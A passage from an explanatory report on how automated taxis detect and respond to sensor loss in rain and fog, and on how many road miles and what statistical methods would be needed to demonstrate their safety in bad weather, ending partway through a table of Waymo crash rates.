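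Once the vehicle has found dirt or water on a sensor, it can try to clean it. Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, built a device for less than €100 that blows a curtain of air across a camera lens. In dry weather, their software detected a pedestrian in every frame. In rain, it detected the pedestrian in 8.3% of frames without the air curtain and 41.6% with it. The test used one camera and 100 seconds of recording in each condition, so the figures may be very different in other rain. Even with the air curtain, the software missed the pedestrian in most of the rain frames, so a vehicle should check that cleaning has worked before it returns to normal speed.

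### Monitoring the ODD

A clean sensor can still lose range in fog. Run-time ODD monitoring compares current conditions with the vehicle's limits, for example by looking for unusual patterns in the sensor's data.

*Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) uses the fact that echoes from a car lie close together, while those from raindrops are usually scattered. Its software divides each lidar frame into cells and scores how closely the distances in each cell cluster. Some lidars produce tight clusters of false echoes in heavy rain, so the score also accounts for unusually weak echoes. A low score suggests that something is disturbing the lidar.

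The researchers tested the method on data from lorries that drove more than 10,000 miles on public roads. They checked one frame per second of data, about 82,800 in total. With a threshold of −0.4, the software correctly flagged about 16,000 frames, mostly disturbed by rain, fog and dust, and wrongly flagged about 250. Passing vehicles, power lines and vegetation caused over 95% of the false flags.

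About 98.5% of the flags were therefore correct. If all the unflagged frames were normal, false flags still came about once every four and a half minutes of normal driving, often enough to make a taxi unusable if it began a fallback at every flag. The table shows the effect of stricter thresholds.

| Threshold | Share of the 16,000 disturbed frames still flagged | False flags | Normal driving per false flag |
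| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.4 | 100% | About 250 | 4.5 minutes |
| −0.5 | Over 70% | About 60 | 18 minutes |
| −1.0 | Over 15% | Fewer than 3 | Over 7 hours |

The strictest threshold removes nearly all the false alarms but also most of the correct ones. The frames it still flags tend to be from the worst weather. The true detection rates are lower than these shares, because nobody counted the disturbed frames that scored above −0.4. A developer could instead require three flags in a row, but at one check a second this would delay the response by two seconds, or 50 metres at 25 m/s. The score measures noise rather than range, so the developer would have to establish how the two are related before using the score to set a speed.

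Disagreement between sensors is another sign of lost sensing. If the radar is tracking ten cars between 60 and 100 metres away and the lidar detects only three of them, the lidar has probably lost range. With two sensors, however, the software cannot tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong. A third sensor can show which is wrong if it fails independently of the other two, but in fog the camera and the lidar may both miss a stopped lorry, and a majority vote would then reject the radar's correct detection.

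Combining sensors can also hide a fault. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that methods that compensate for a weakened sensor don't necessarily identify it. A taxi might drive normally with a failing lidar until rain affects its cameras too, and then lose much of its sensing at once.

The perception software's confidence scores can also help, since they often fall in bad weather. But a neural network can give wrong outputs high confidence when its input differs from its training data. Out-of-distribution detection looks for such input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the ODD from the approximation of it that an AI system learns. For example, a shower of 8 mm/h at dusk may be within an ODD limit of 10 mm/h but look unlike anything in the training data.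 *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) similarly finds that limits on weather or speed do not always match the limits of the data. A vehicle therefore needs to monitor both whether it is within its ODD and whether its sensor input resembles the training data.

A learned monitor also needs evidence that it works. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural detectors from its method because each would need its own training, assurance and operational design domain (ODD).

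Weather stations and roadside gauges avoid this problem and do not depend on the vehicle's sensors. However, they measure the weather away from the vehicle and cannot detect water on a lens. At Cardington, water on the lens spoiled some of the camera images even in light rain.

### Why gradual loss is harder to catch

Gradual sensor degradation is harder to detect than a sudden loss of data. A simple timer can detect that a loose cable has stopped a sensor's data, but as fog slowly thickens, the data keep arriving and each frame looks much like the one before.

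*When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a ground robot in smoke-filled tunnels, where both kinds of loss occurred. The robot normally worked out its position from its lidar and switched to radar if either of two checks failed. The first check failed if no new lidar scan arrived for 1.5 seconds. The second used a network, trained only on normal data, that reconstructed measurements from the last 100 scans and made larger errors when the data were unusual. The software averaged the latest 50 errors to avoid reacting to a single odd scan.

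The lidar data gradually deteriorated in one tunnel and stopped in another. The robot switched to radar in both, and did not switch needlessly in clear air. Mukherjee and colleagues had no independent record of the robot's position, so they could not measure how accurately it estimated its position after the switch.

Averaging the errors delays the alarm. The lidar produced about five scans a second. Suppose the normal error is half the alarm threshold, and dense smoke instantly raises it to twice the threshold. The average crosses the threshold after 17 scans, or 3.4 seconds. If thinner smoke raises the error to only 1.2 times the threshold, the average takes 36 scans, or 7.2 seconds, to cross it. A taxi at 25 m/s would travel 180 metres in that time. A lidar that scanned twice as often would halve the delay, but slowly thickening fog would lengthen it because the error would rise gradually.

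A monitor that continually adjusts its baseline to recent data may miss thickening fog entirely, because the baseline shifts with the fog. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping a fixed reference from clear weather, though the monitor may then raise false alarms on unfamiliar roads.

A monitor may also fail along with the sensor it checks. If the taxi estimates its lidar range from the most distant echo, a reflective road sign 150 metres away can make the range seem long enough, even if the lidar would miss a person in a dark coat at 50 metres. On an empty road there may be no distant echoes even in clear weather. The taxi could instead compare the lidar with its radar, or record how far away it first detects lamp posts that are on its map. The second check works only if the posts are about as hard to detect as a pedestrian.

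### Deciding whether to continue

After detecting a loss, the vehicle must compare what it can still do with what the situation demands. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes this comparison for a car following another on a motorway when rain begins. It uses one threshold for whether the car could brake hard enough to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead made an emergency stop, and another for how long the car needs to become safe again. The car continues if it meets both thresholds and otherwise begins a minimal risk manoeuvre.

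Suppose the taxi and the car ahead are both travelling at 25 m/s. On a dry road, the taxi assumes that it can brake at 6 m/s² after half a second and that the other car might brake at 8 m/s², so it needs a gap of about 26 metres. When rain starts, it lowers these braking rates to 4 and 6 m/s², and the required gap grows to about 39 metres. A taxi following at 26 metres is now too close, but if it slows to 23 m/s, 26 metres is enough again. With gentle braking at 1 m/s², this takes about two seconds. The car ahead could brake during that time, so the developer has to decide whether the extra risk is acceptable.

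### Degraded modes

Brettin and colleagues call a system "fail-degraded" if it performs below its normal level but remains safe, and "fail-safe" if it stops performing its function and moves to a defined safe condition. The table gives an invented policy for how the taxi responds to different losses of sensing.

| Loss | Remaining problem | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward range falls to 40 metres in fog | The taxi cannot detect fast traffic early enough at junctions | Slow to 16 m/s; make no turns across traffic; leave at the next exit |
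| Slush covers the sensors on the left | The taxi may miss a car in the next lane | Make no lane changes to the left |
| The front lidar fails at night | The camera has a shorter range | Reduce speed and avoid unlit roads |
| All forward sensors fail | The taxi cannot detect new obstacles ahead | Brake to a stop within the space it last observed to be free |

A single measure of sensing for the whole vehicle would miss the slush, because the taxi's sensors still work in every other direction. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, therefore check sensing separately in each direction. The slush also limits where the taxi can stop if the hard shoulder is on the left, as it is in Britain. The policy has to account for this before the taxi needs to stop.

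The developer also needs a rule for leaving degraded mode. If the taxi slows down when its sensing range falls below 40 metres and speeds up as soon as it exceeds 40, patchy fog could make it change speed every few seconds, which would confuse the drivers behind. The taxi could instead wait to speed up until the range has stayed above 60 metres for five minutes.

A Level 3 car can also ask its user to take over, as long as it still has enough sensing to drive safely until the user does.

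### Stopping in the lane or driving on slowly

ISO 23793-1, an international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres, covers two simple ones. In a straight stop, the vehicle brakes without steering, and in an in-lane stop, it follows its lane while braking. Both are easier than finding a hard shoulder in fog, but they can leave the vehicle stopped in front of fast traffic.

According to Brettin and colleagues, SAE gives stopping in the lane as an example of a failure mitigation strategy, which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition. They argue that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere safe. In an earlier study, several of them simulated a remotely driven vehicle that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied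 the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that the stop could be unsafe under their assumptions.

For example, a driver approaching the taxi from behind on the dual carriageway at 25 m/s sees it through the fog at 60 metres, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s². If the taxi is standing still, the driver needs about 116 metres to stop and hits it at 21 m/s (76 km/h). If the taxi is moving at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by about 51 metres before the driver slows to the same speed, so the two cars do not collide.

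Driving on slowly also means fewer vehicles come up behind the taxi than if it stopped in the lane. Suppose a lay-by is 600 metres ahead and the lane carries ten vehicles a minute at 25 m/s. At 10 m/s, the taxi reaches the lay-by in a minute, and about six vehicles catch up with it. If it stopped in the lane and waited 20 minutes for recovery, about 200 would approach it.

To drive at 10 m/s, the taxi must still be able to sense at least 17.5 metres ahead, follow the lane and recognise the lay-by. If it can, driving on is probably much safer than stopping on a fast road. If it has lost all forward sensing, it should stop, because otherwise it could hit a person or vehicle it cannot detect. Stopping in the lane is also more defensible on a quiet street where traffic moves at 30 km/h. A developer who programs the same response for every case will therefore sometimes get it wrong.

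### When a storm stops the whole fleet

An operator can avoid many of these decisions by keeping its taxis out of bad weather. Suppose a fleet of 100 taxis serves a city with 20 foggy mornings a year. The forecast predicts fog on 16 of them and gives 30 false warnings. An operator that suspends service after every warning loses 46 mornings of business, and its taxis still drive in fog on four mornings. The fleet would have up to 400 fallbacks a year instead of 2,000.

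The operator can lose less business by suspending service only where fog usually forms, such as on roads along a river. It can also check the forecast before each trip, because the next ten minutes are easier to predict than a whole morning. Both methods require someone with the authority to suspend service even when demand for taxis is high.

If a storm arrives without warning, the taxis will need help at about the same time. On an ordinary day, 100 taxis that each need help once every ten hours make ten requests an hour. Five remote assistants who spend three minutes on each request can handle 100 an hour. But if a cloudburst stops all 100 taxis within a few minutes, the last one will wait about an hour, which is dangerous if it is in a live lane. The operator should therefore help taxis in live lanes first, and send the others to car parks before the storm reaches them.

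Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, compare two kinds of remote help. A remote assistant gives information or advice to the automated system, which still does the driving. A remote driver controls the vehicle directly. Hans and Walter argue that an assistant can resolve a difficult traffic situation only after the vehicle has stopped, while a remote driver can take over while it is moving. On their account, assistants could help taxis leave after a storm but could prevent the initial wave of stops only by rerouting the taxis beforehand.

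Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and the comparison is based on reasoning about cases rather than an experiment. Remote driving also needs a faster and more reliable connection. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) excluded rain, snow, ice and darkness, so its results provide little support for using remote drivers in a storm.

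### Testing the response

Engineers can test the response by fault injection, deliberately corrupting or removing sensor data to see what the system does. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) blurred camera images and reduced their contrast to imitate snow. It also cut off the radar data and simulated a vehicle that was not there.

The toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released has 94 routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each routine has four severity levels. The software labels every affected frame, so engineers can measure how many frames pass before a monitor reacts to a fault and how often it reacts to frames without one.

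These routines alter recordings, so the recorded drive continues at its original speed even if the taxi would have slowed down after a fault. Engineers can therefore use a recording to test whether the vehicle detects the loss, but they need a simulator or a track to test whether it responds safely. Possenti and colleagues list several tools that inject faults while a simulated vehicle is driving.

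No developer can test every combination of faults. Any two of the 94 routines, each at one of four severities, can be combined in 69,936 ways, before the developer varies the road, traffic or weather. Complete failures are the easiest to inject but may not be the most dangerous. In Neumeister and Pape's ice tests, thick ice switched off the driver assistance, but under thin ice it kept running and followed the vehicle ahead more closely.

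Track tests use real brakes, tyres and sensors, but only a few runs are practical. Testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a fallback fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. They also cannot safely put ordinary drivers behind a stopped car in thick fog, so they have to use simulation or records of real crashes to study how following traffic behaves.

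### How much redundancy is enough?

Engineers disagree about how much redundancy a Level 4 vehicle needs. The cautious approach is to duplicate every important sensor, computer and power supply so that the vehicle can continue after any single failure. Ferreira and Fallahi argue that this can add cost without adding useful protection, and that the amount of redundancy should depend on the ODD, the possible faults, and whether the vehicle must keep driving after a fault or only needs to stop.

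One method scores each sensor from 0 to 1 for each task. To combine the scores, it multiplies each sensor's shortfall from 1 and subtracts the product from 1. Suppose that in rain the camera scores 0.5, the lidar 0.6 and the radar 0.4. The combined score is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.88. If the lidar fails, the score falls to 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.70. If continuing to drive requires 0.8 and stopping requires 0.5, the vehicle has enough redundancy to stop but not to continue.

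Ferreira and Fallahi applied a fuller version of this method to an invented vehicle with invented costs. Removing parts alone offered little scope for savings, while moving sensors and merging functions produced more designs that met their safety requirements. The best design cost 5.55% less than the original. This example shows how the method works, but not how much a real developer would save. The formula also does not account for fog that weakens several sensors at once, and they say engineers must model such common causes separately.

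Brettin and colleagues propose a separate system that only performs the minimal risk manoeuvre. They developed it for vehicles that use remote driving, but it could also protect an automated taxi from a failure in its main software. A simple system like this is easier to test than a complete second driving system. In fog, however, it would need sensors that still work when the main ones do not, so a spare computer connected to the same lidar would be little help.

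Much of this disagreement depends on whether an immediate stop is acceptable throughout the ODD. A shuttle in a park at 15 km/h can stop almost anywhere, so it may need only enough redundancy to brake. A taxi on a dual carriageway may have to drive several hundred metres to a lay-by, so after any likely failure it still needs forward sensing, some side sensing and working steering.

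## How many road miles would prove safety in bad weather

Driving on public roads tests the sensors, software, brakes and fallback together, in real weather and ordinary traffic. But serious crashes are rare and most driving happens in good weather, so a fleet has to cover an enormous distance before anyone can judge its safety in heavy rain from its crash record.

### The basic calculation

Suppose deaths occur at an average rate of *r* per mile, and the risk in each mile does not depend on what happened in the others. The number of deaths in *n* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, and the chance of having none is e^(−*rn*). To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below *r*, a fleet has to drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate *r* would have had at most a 5% chance of doing the same:

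e^(−*rn*) ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 20 / *r*, or about 3.0/*r*

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3.0 by this rate gives about 275 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock reached the same figure with a nearly identical formula that treats each mile as a separate trial. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

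At 95% confidence, a fleet whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty. This does not mean that a fleet that passes has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely the fleet was to be safe before the test.

One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and the developer has to decide in advance how many deaths the test allows. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns that extending a failed test makes it easier for an unsafe system to pass. If a developer plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, has one, and continues to 435 million, a fleet with a death rate exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

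Showing that an ADS is safer than human drivers takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the ADS's true death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, a fleet needs to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement at 95% confidence. If the rate is only 5% lower, the fleet needs 215 billion miles.

### Dividing the miles by weather

Kalra and Paddock used totals for all weather. If heavy rain makes up 1% of a fleet's driving and the fleet has to meet the same limit in heavy rain alone, it needs 275 million miles in heavy rain. To get them, it would have to drive 27.5 billion miles in total, which would take the 100 cars about 1,250 years.

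Today's fleets are larger. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) estimates that Waymo's driverless cars covered about 116 million miles in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. At that pace, driving 27.5 billion miles would take more than 200 years.

The table shows how far a fleet has to drive without each kind of event to match Kalra and Paddock's human rates.

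| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed in any one condition | Total if the condition is 1% of driving | Total if it is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 27.5 billion | 275 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 390 million | 3.9 billion |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 160 million | 1.6 billion |

Human crash rates in heavy rain are probably higher than these all-weather rates, so a regulator might set a more lenient limit. If the limit were 50% higher, the required distance would fall from 27.5 billion miles to about 18 billion.

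The human crash rate in rain is hard to establish. Even the all-weather rate is uncertain, according to Kalra and Paddock, because people do not report every crash and roads become safer over time. They say the true rate could be 382 crashes per 100 million miles, rather than the reported 190. To find the rate in heavy rain, analysts also need to know how many miles people drive in it, which odometers do not record.

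### An average that hides a failure

In this invented example, heavy rain makes up 1% of driving. The figures are crashes per million miles.

| | Other weather | Heavy rain | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human drivers | 2 | 3 | 2.01 |
| ADS | 0.5 | 5 | 0.545 |

Like the earlier ADS that was dangerous in fog, this one does well on average. It crashes about 73% less often than human drivers overall but 67% more often in heavy rain.

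Suppose the fleet drives 200 million miles, which Jang reports as Waymo's total in February 2026. It would be expected to have about 109 crashes, compared with 402 for human drivers. In the 2 million of those miles driven in heavy rain, it would be expected to have ten crashes, compared with six for human drivers.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers in heavy rain would have ten or more crashes about 8% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, ten crashes are not enough to show that the ADS is less safe.

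Eleven crashes would be enough to show the problem, but an ADS this bad has only a 42% chance of having that many. The fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles to have a roughly 80% chance of exposing the problem.

Showing that a good ADS is safe is just as hard. The fleet could have at most one crash in the 2 million miles if it is to show, with 95% confidence, that it crashes less often than human drivers in heavy rain. An ADS that crashes half as often as humans in those conditions would stay within that limit only 20% of the time.

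Any result from two to ten crashes is inconclusive, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator that allows driving in heavy rain until someone proves it dangerous will probably let the bad ADS continue, while one that requires proof of safety first will probably keep the good ADS off wet roads.

The same problem applies to published comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises studies of up to 56.7 million miles, which found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers overall. If 1% of those miles were in heavy rain, human drivers at the example's crash rates would have had fewer than two crashes over that distance.

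### Why the miles do not simply add up

The calculation assumes that the ADS stays the same while the miles accumulate, but developers keep updating its software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a system can improve over the years even though some updates make it worse. If a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and receives an update every two months, each version drives about 200,000 miles in heavy rain. The ADS in the example would have about one crash in that distance, which is far too few to compare one version with the next.

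Outsiders can't tell the versions apart. Jang found only three version labels in the reports of 648 Waymo crashes, and about 99% of the crashes had the same label.

Crashes in bad weather may also come in clusters. Suppose the fleet's 2 million miles of heavy rain come from 20 storms. On average, one storm in 20 floods the roads, and the ADS has ten crashes in each storm that does and none in the others. It therefore averages five crashes per million miles of heavy rain. If those crashes were independent, the chance of having none in 2 million miles would be about 1 in 22,000. But because they happen only when roads flood, the fleet has a 36% chance of encountering no floods in 20 storms and therefore having no crashes.

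The fleet would need to drive through 59 storms to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one flood. For this kind of hazard, a developer should count storms as well as miles. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats miles as independent, and they plan to study what happens when failures are related.

Operators also choose when to drive. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a measured crash rate applies only to the conditions in which the fleet drove. Suppose human drivers have 2.5 crashes per million miles in ordinary heavy rain and 7.5 in cloudbursts, which make up a tenth of their heavy-rain miles. Their average is 3.0. An ADS that stays parked during cloudbursts and has 2.8 crashes per million miles looks 7% safer than human drivers, even though its crash rate is 12% higher than theirs in ordinary heavy rain.

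Avoiding cloudbursts is sensible, but the crash rate then supports a claim about ordinary heavy rain only.

Miles driven in one city also don't easily show how safe a system is in another. Jang estimates that Waymo's reported crash rate was more than three times as high in Austin as in Phoenix, although the reports include crashes that other drivers caused. Drainage and the behaviour of other drivers in rain probably vary between cities too.

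### Counting lesser events

Developers can measure the rates of crashes and injuries much sooner than the rate of deaths. To show that it matches the human rate of reported crashes in heavy rain, a fleet would need to drive 1.6 million miles in heavy rain without a crash. It could collect those miles faster by driving where heavy rain is more common. If a quarter of its miles were in heavy rain, it would need 6.4 million miles in total, compared with 160 million if only 1% were.

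*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* rates this use of "high yield" routes poorly for validity, though it describes its ratings as subjective. The routes may differ from normal ones in traffic and speed as well as rain. The approach still seems worthwhile for bad weather, since the alternative is to wait for rain in dry places such as Phoenix.

A bigger problem is that minor crashes may have different causes from serious ones. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) analyses 1,477 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Of these, 1,336 caused no injuries, 109 caused minor injuries, and 32 caused moderate or worse ones. Most of the 1,477 crashes happened in clear weather on dry roads, and the automated vehicle was most often stopped or parked.

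A low count of such crashes mainly shows that other drivers rarely hit the vehicle, and is weak evidence that the vehicle will detect a pedestrian in heavy rain. The proportion of serious crashes may also change with the weather. About one in 46 of these crashes caused a moderate or worse injury, but the proportion could be far higher in rain if the main danger there is that the vehicle fails to detect pedestrians.

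Test drivers take over from the ADS much more often than it crashes. Zhao and colleagues warn against using these disengagements to measure safety, because they depend on the driver as well as the ADS. In heavy rain, a nervous driver may take over when the ADS is working well, while a driver who has learned to trust it may not notice that it has failed to detect a car. Rewarding companies for low numbers would encourage them to reduce disengagements even if this didn't make driving safer.

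A more promising approach is to multiply how often a dangerous situation arises by how often the vehicle fails in it. Scenario testing does the same, but this approach uses track tests instead of simulations. Suppose people cross in front of the taxi at most 500 times per million miles driven in rain, and the taxi fails to stop at most once in 1,000 crossings. It would hit at most 0.5 pedestrians per million miles. Engineers can count crossings on public roads and test on a track whether the taxi stops. If they establish each limit with 97.5% confidence, the combined limit holds with at least 95% confidence.

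Demonstrating the same limit would take about 3,700 track runs without a failure or 6 million miles of driving in rain without hitting a pedestrian. The track result holds only if the artificial rain and dummies are as difficult for the system as real rain and real people.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Time to collision is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds. Very short times are more common than crashes, and researchers can use them with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to estimate how often the time would reach zero, meaning a crash.

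*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the procedure. Analysts select encounters with a time to collision below some threshold, fit a curve to how their frequency falls as that time shortens, and extend the curve to a time of zero, when the vehicles collide. The method needs no crash records. According to the paper, earlier studies found that it predicted crash frequencies more accurately than regression models did.

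The extrapolation is very sensitive to the shape of the curve. Suppose a fleet records 100 encounters in heavy rain with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. The table shows three curves that could describe these encounters, all with a scale of 0.25 seconds.

| Shape parameter | Expected below 1.0 s | Expected below 0.5 s | Predicted crashes per 10,000 such encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
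| −0.1 | 11 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0 | 14 | 1.8 | 25 |
| +0.1 | 16 | 3.5 | 91 |

With 100 encounters, the standard error of the shape parameter is about 0.1, so chance could easily shift an analyst's estimate from one row to the next. Between those rows, the observed counts would differ by only a few encounters, but the predicted number of crashes would differ severalfold. A fleet has plenty of near misses to fit such a curve in dry weather, but far fewer in heavy rain.

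*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied extreme value models to sensor data from Waymo's cars and compared the estimated near misses with the observed ones. The estimates were reasonably precise, but some severe near misses fell outside the estimated intervals. Errors in estimating these events matter most because they are the closest to a crash. Comparing estimates with near misses does not show whether the method predicts crashes.

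In fog, a car may also fail to detect a pedestrian. It then can't record how close it came to hitting them, so its log will be missing some of the worst near misses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews methods that use fixed roadside sensors. These sensors could record some of the encounters a car misses, although roadside cameras and lidars lose range in fog too.

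The curve may also describe the wrong kind of event. Most near misses probably happen when a car detects a hazard but brakes late, whereas the worst crashes in fog may happen when it never brakes. More data on late braking would not show how often the car fails to brake.

### Starting from earlier evidence

The classical calculation leaves out what the developer knew before the first mile. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each possible death rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But when deaths are rare, an optimistic prior can determine the result.

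Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to limit this danger. The developer states only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the death rate is a hundred times lower than the human rate". They then use the least favourable prior that fits this statement. If there have been no deaths, that prior puts the remaining 10% of the probability on a rate just above the human one, because a barely unsafe vehicle is the hardest to detect.

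Let *θ* be the developer's initial confidence, *ε* the target rate and *p* the human rate. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the vehicle meets the limit are

*θ*/(1 − *θ*) × e^((*p* − *ε*)*n*)

For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1. With *θ* = 0.9 they start at 9 to 1, so the evidence from the miles driven has to multiply them by only 19/9.

| Initial confidence | Miles without a death |
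| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

A developer who is 90% confident at the start needs a quarter of the classical 275 million miles, and one who is 95% confident needs none. With this method, much of the proof of safety therefore has to come from the evidence for the initial confidence instead of the road test.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify thoroughly, such as one that stops the car. That might work well for a software fault in clear weather. In fog, the safety system may depend on the same degraded sensors as the main system, so the developer would need to justify the 90% separately for fog. Even with that justification, the fleet would need to drive 69 million miles in fog.

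Under Zhao and colleagues' formula and assumptions, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because, under the least favourable prior, the vehicle is either so nearly perfect that a death is extremely unlikely or slightly worse than human drivers, and a death makes the second possibility far more likely.

The method can also apply evidence from one setting to another. Suppose a fleet has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and moves to a second. If the developer is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the fleet needs to drive no more miles. If the developer is 99% confident, the fleet needs about 19 million more, and if 80% confident, about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the 69 million for the first city because the developer no longer has the strong initial confidence it had there.

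*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to seasons. In its invented example, difficult situations make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones.

Most developers have the opposite problem, because they have plenty of miles in dry weather and want to drive in winter. The method depends on believing that the new conditions are no worse, and few people would believe that about snow. Under Zhao and colleagues' theorem, if the developer is 90% confident about the target rate in summer but only 10% confident that winter is no more dangerous, the guaranteed confidence about winter is zero, so the developer should start again without the summer miles.

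Incomplete records can also lead to safety claims that are too optimistic, even when assessors use them cautiously. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They consider a safety monitor that decides whether to override the driving software. In 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and misses a danger twice. If the log records only that there were four errors, the assessor doesn't know how many were dangerous. A fleet log that leaves out the weather would create a similar uncertainty about performance in rain.

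### Pooling cities without pooling weather

Insurers often have to set a price for a group with few claims. They take a weighted average of the group's own claim rate and the rate for all groups, and give the group's own rate more weight as its data accumulate. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

Jang applied it to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities. Jang estimated the mileage from Waymo's published totals and gives a plausible range of 100 to 130 million miles.

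| City | Crashes | Own rate per million miles | Weight on own rate | Pooled rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | 254 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin had the fewest miles, so its pooled rate is close to the overall rate of 5.59. Even in Phoenix, with an estimated 47 million miles, the city's own data gets less than half the weight in its pooled rate. Heavy rain within one city provides far less data than the citywide totals, which are already too small to use without pooling.

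Jang predicted each city's crashes from the other three, and more detailed versions of partial pooling did much better than a single rate for all cities. Jang also gave more weight to similar cities, but this made no clear difference. Simulations suggested that detecting a benefit would take about twelve cities.

The study contains almost no information about the effect of weather. In Jang's model, the share of operating hours in rain has an estimated coefficient of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.41. A positive coefficient means more crashes in rainier cities, but with this much uncertainty the true effect could easily be zero or negative. The estimate also compares rainy cities with dry ones, so it would not show directly whether the cars crash more often while it is raining.

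Jang also predicted crash rates for cities where the model had no local data. The 95% interval is 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and 0.045 to 11.3 for Miami, a 250-fold range. The central estimates, about one crash per million miles or less, are far below the rates in the four existing cities. This is probably because Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. That effect multiplies the rate by about six for the version in nearly all the crash reports.

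The model rates Austin and Phoenix as the existing cities most similar to Denver, but it measures similarity by roads, population, land use and past crashes, not snow. An insurer pricing a year of mostly dry driving might accept that, but a regulator should not rely on it when deciding whether the cars may drive in a Denver winter.

Pooling different kinds of weather could hide the failure that a regulator needs to find. The ADS in the earlier example has five crashes per million miles in heavy rain and 0.545 overall. If an analyst gives the heavy-rain rate a weight of 0.3, the pooled estimate for heavy rain is

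0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.545 ≈ 1.9

This is below the human rate of 3, so the ADS would now appear safer than human drivers in heavy rain. The analyst should instead pool heavy rain in Houston with heavy rain in Miami, and keep both separate from the sunny days.

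## Crash records of deployed fleets

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 170.7 million miles by December 2025, according to Jang, and Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million by June 2026. Several research teams have compared the fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers in the same cities, and all found that Waymo's cars crash much less often. But none of these comparisons gives the number of miles driven in rain or fog, so outsiders cannot use them to calculate a crash rate for bad weather.

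### The main comparisons

Waymo's own researchers wrote the best-known peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025). It covered 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of them. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the headline results, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians.

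Waymo applies the same method to newer data on its safety website. The table gives crashes with any reported injury per million miles, up to June 2026.

| City | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
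| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
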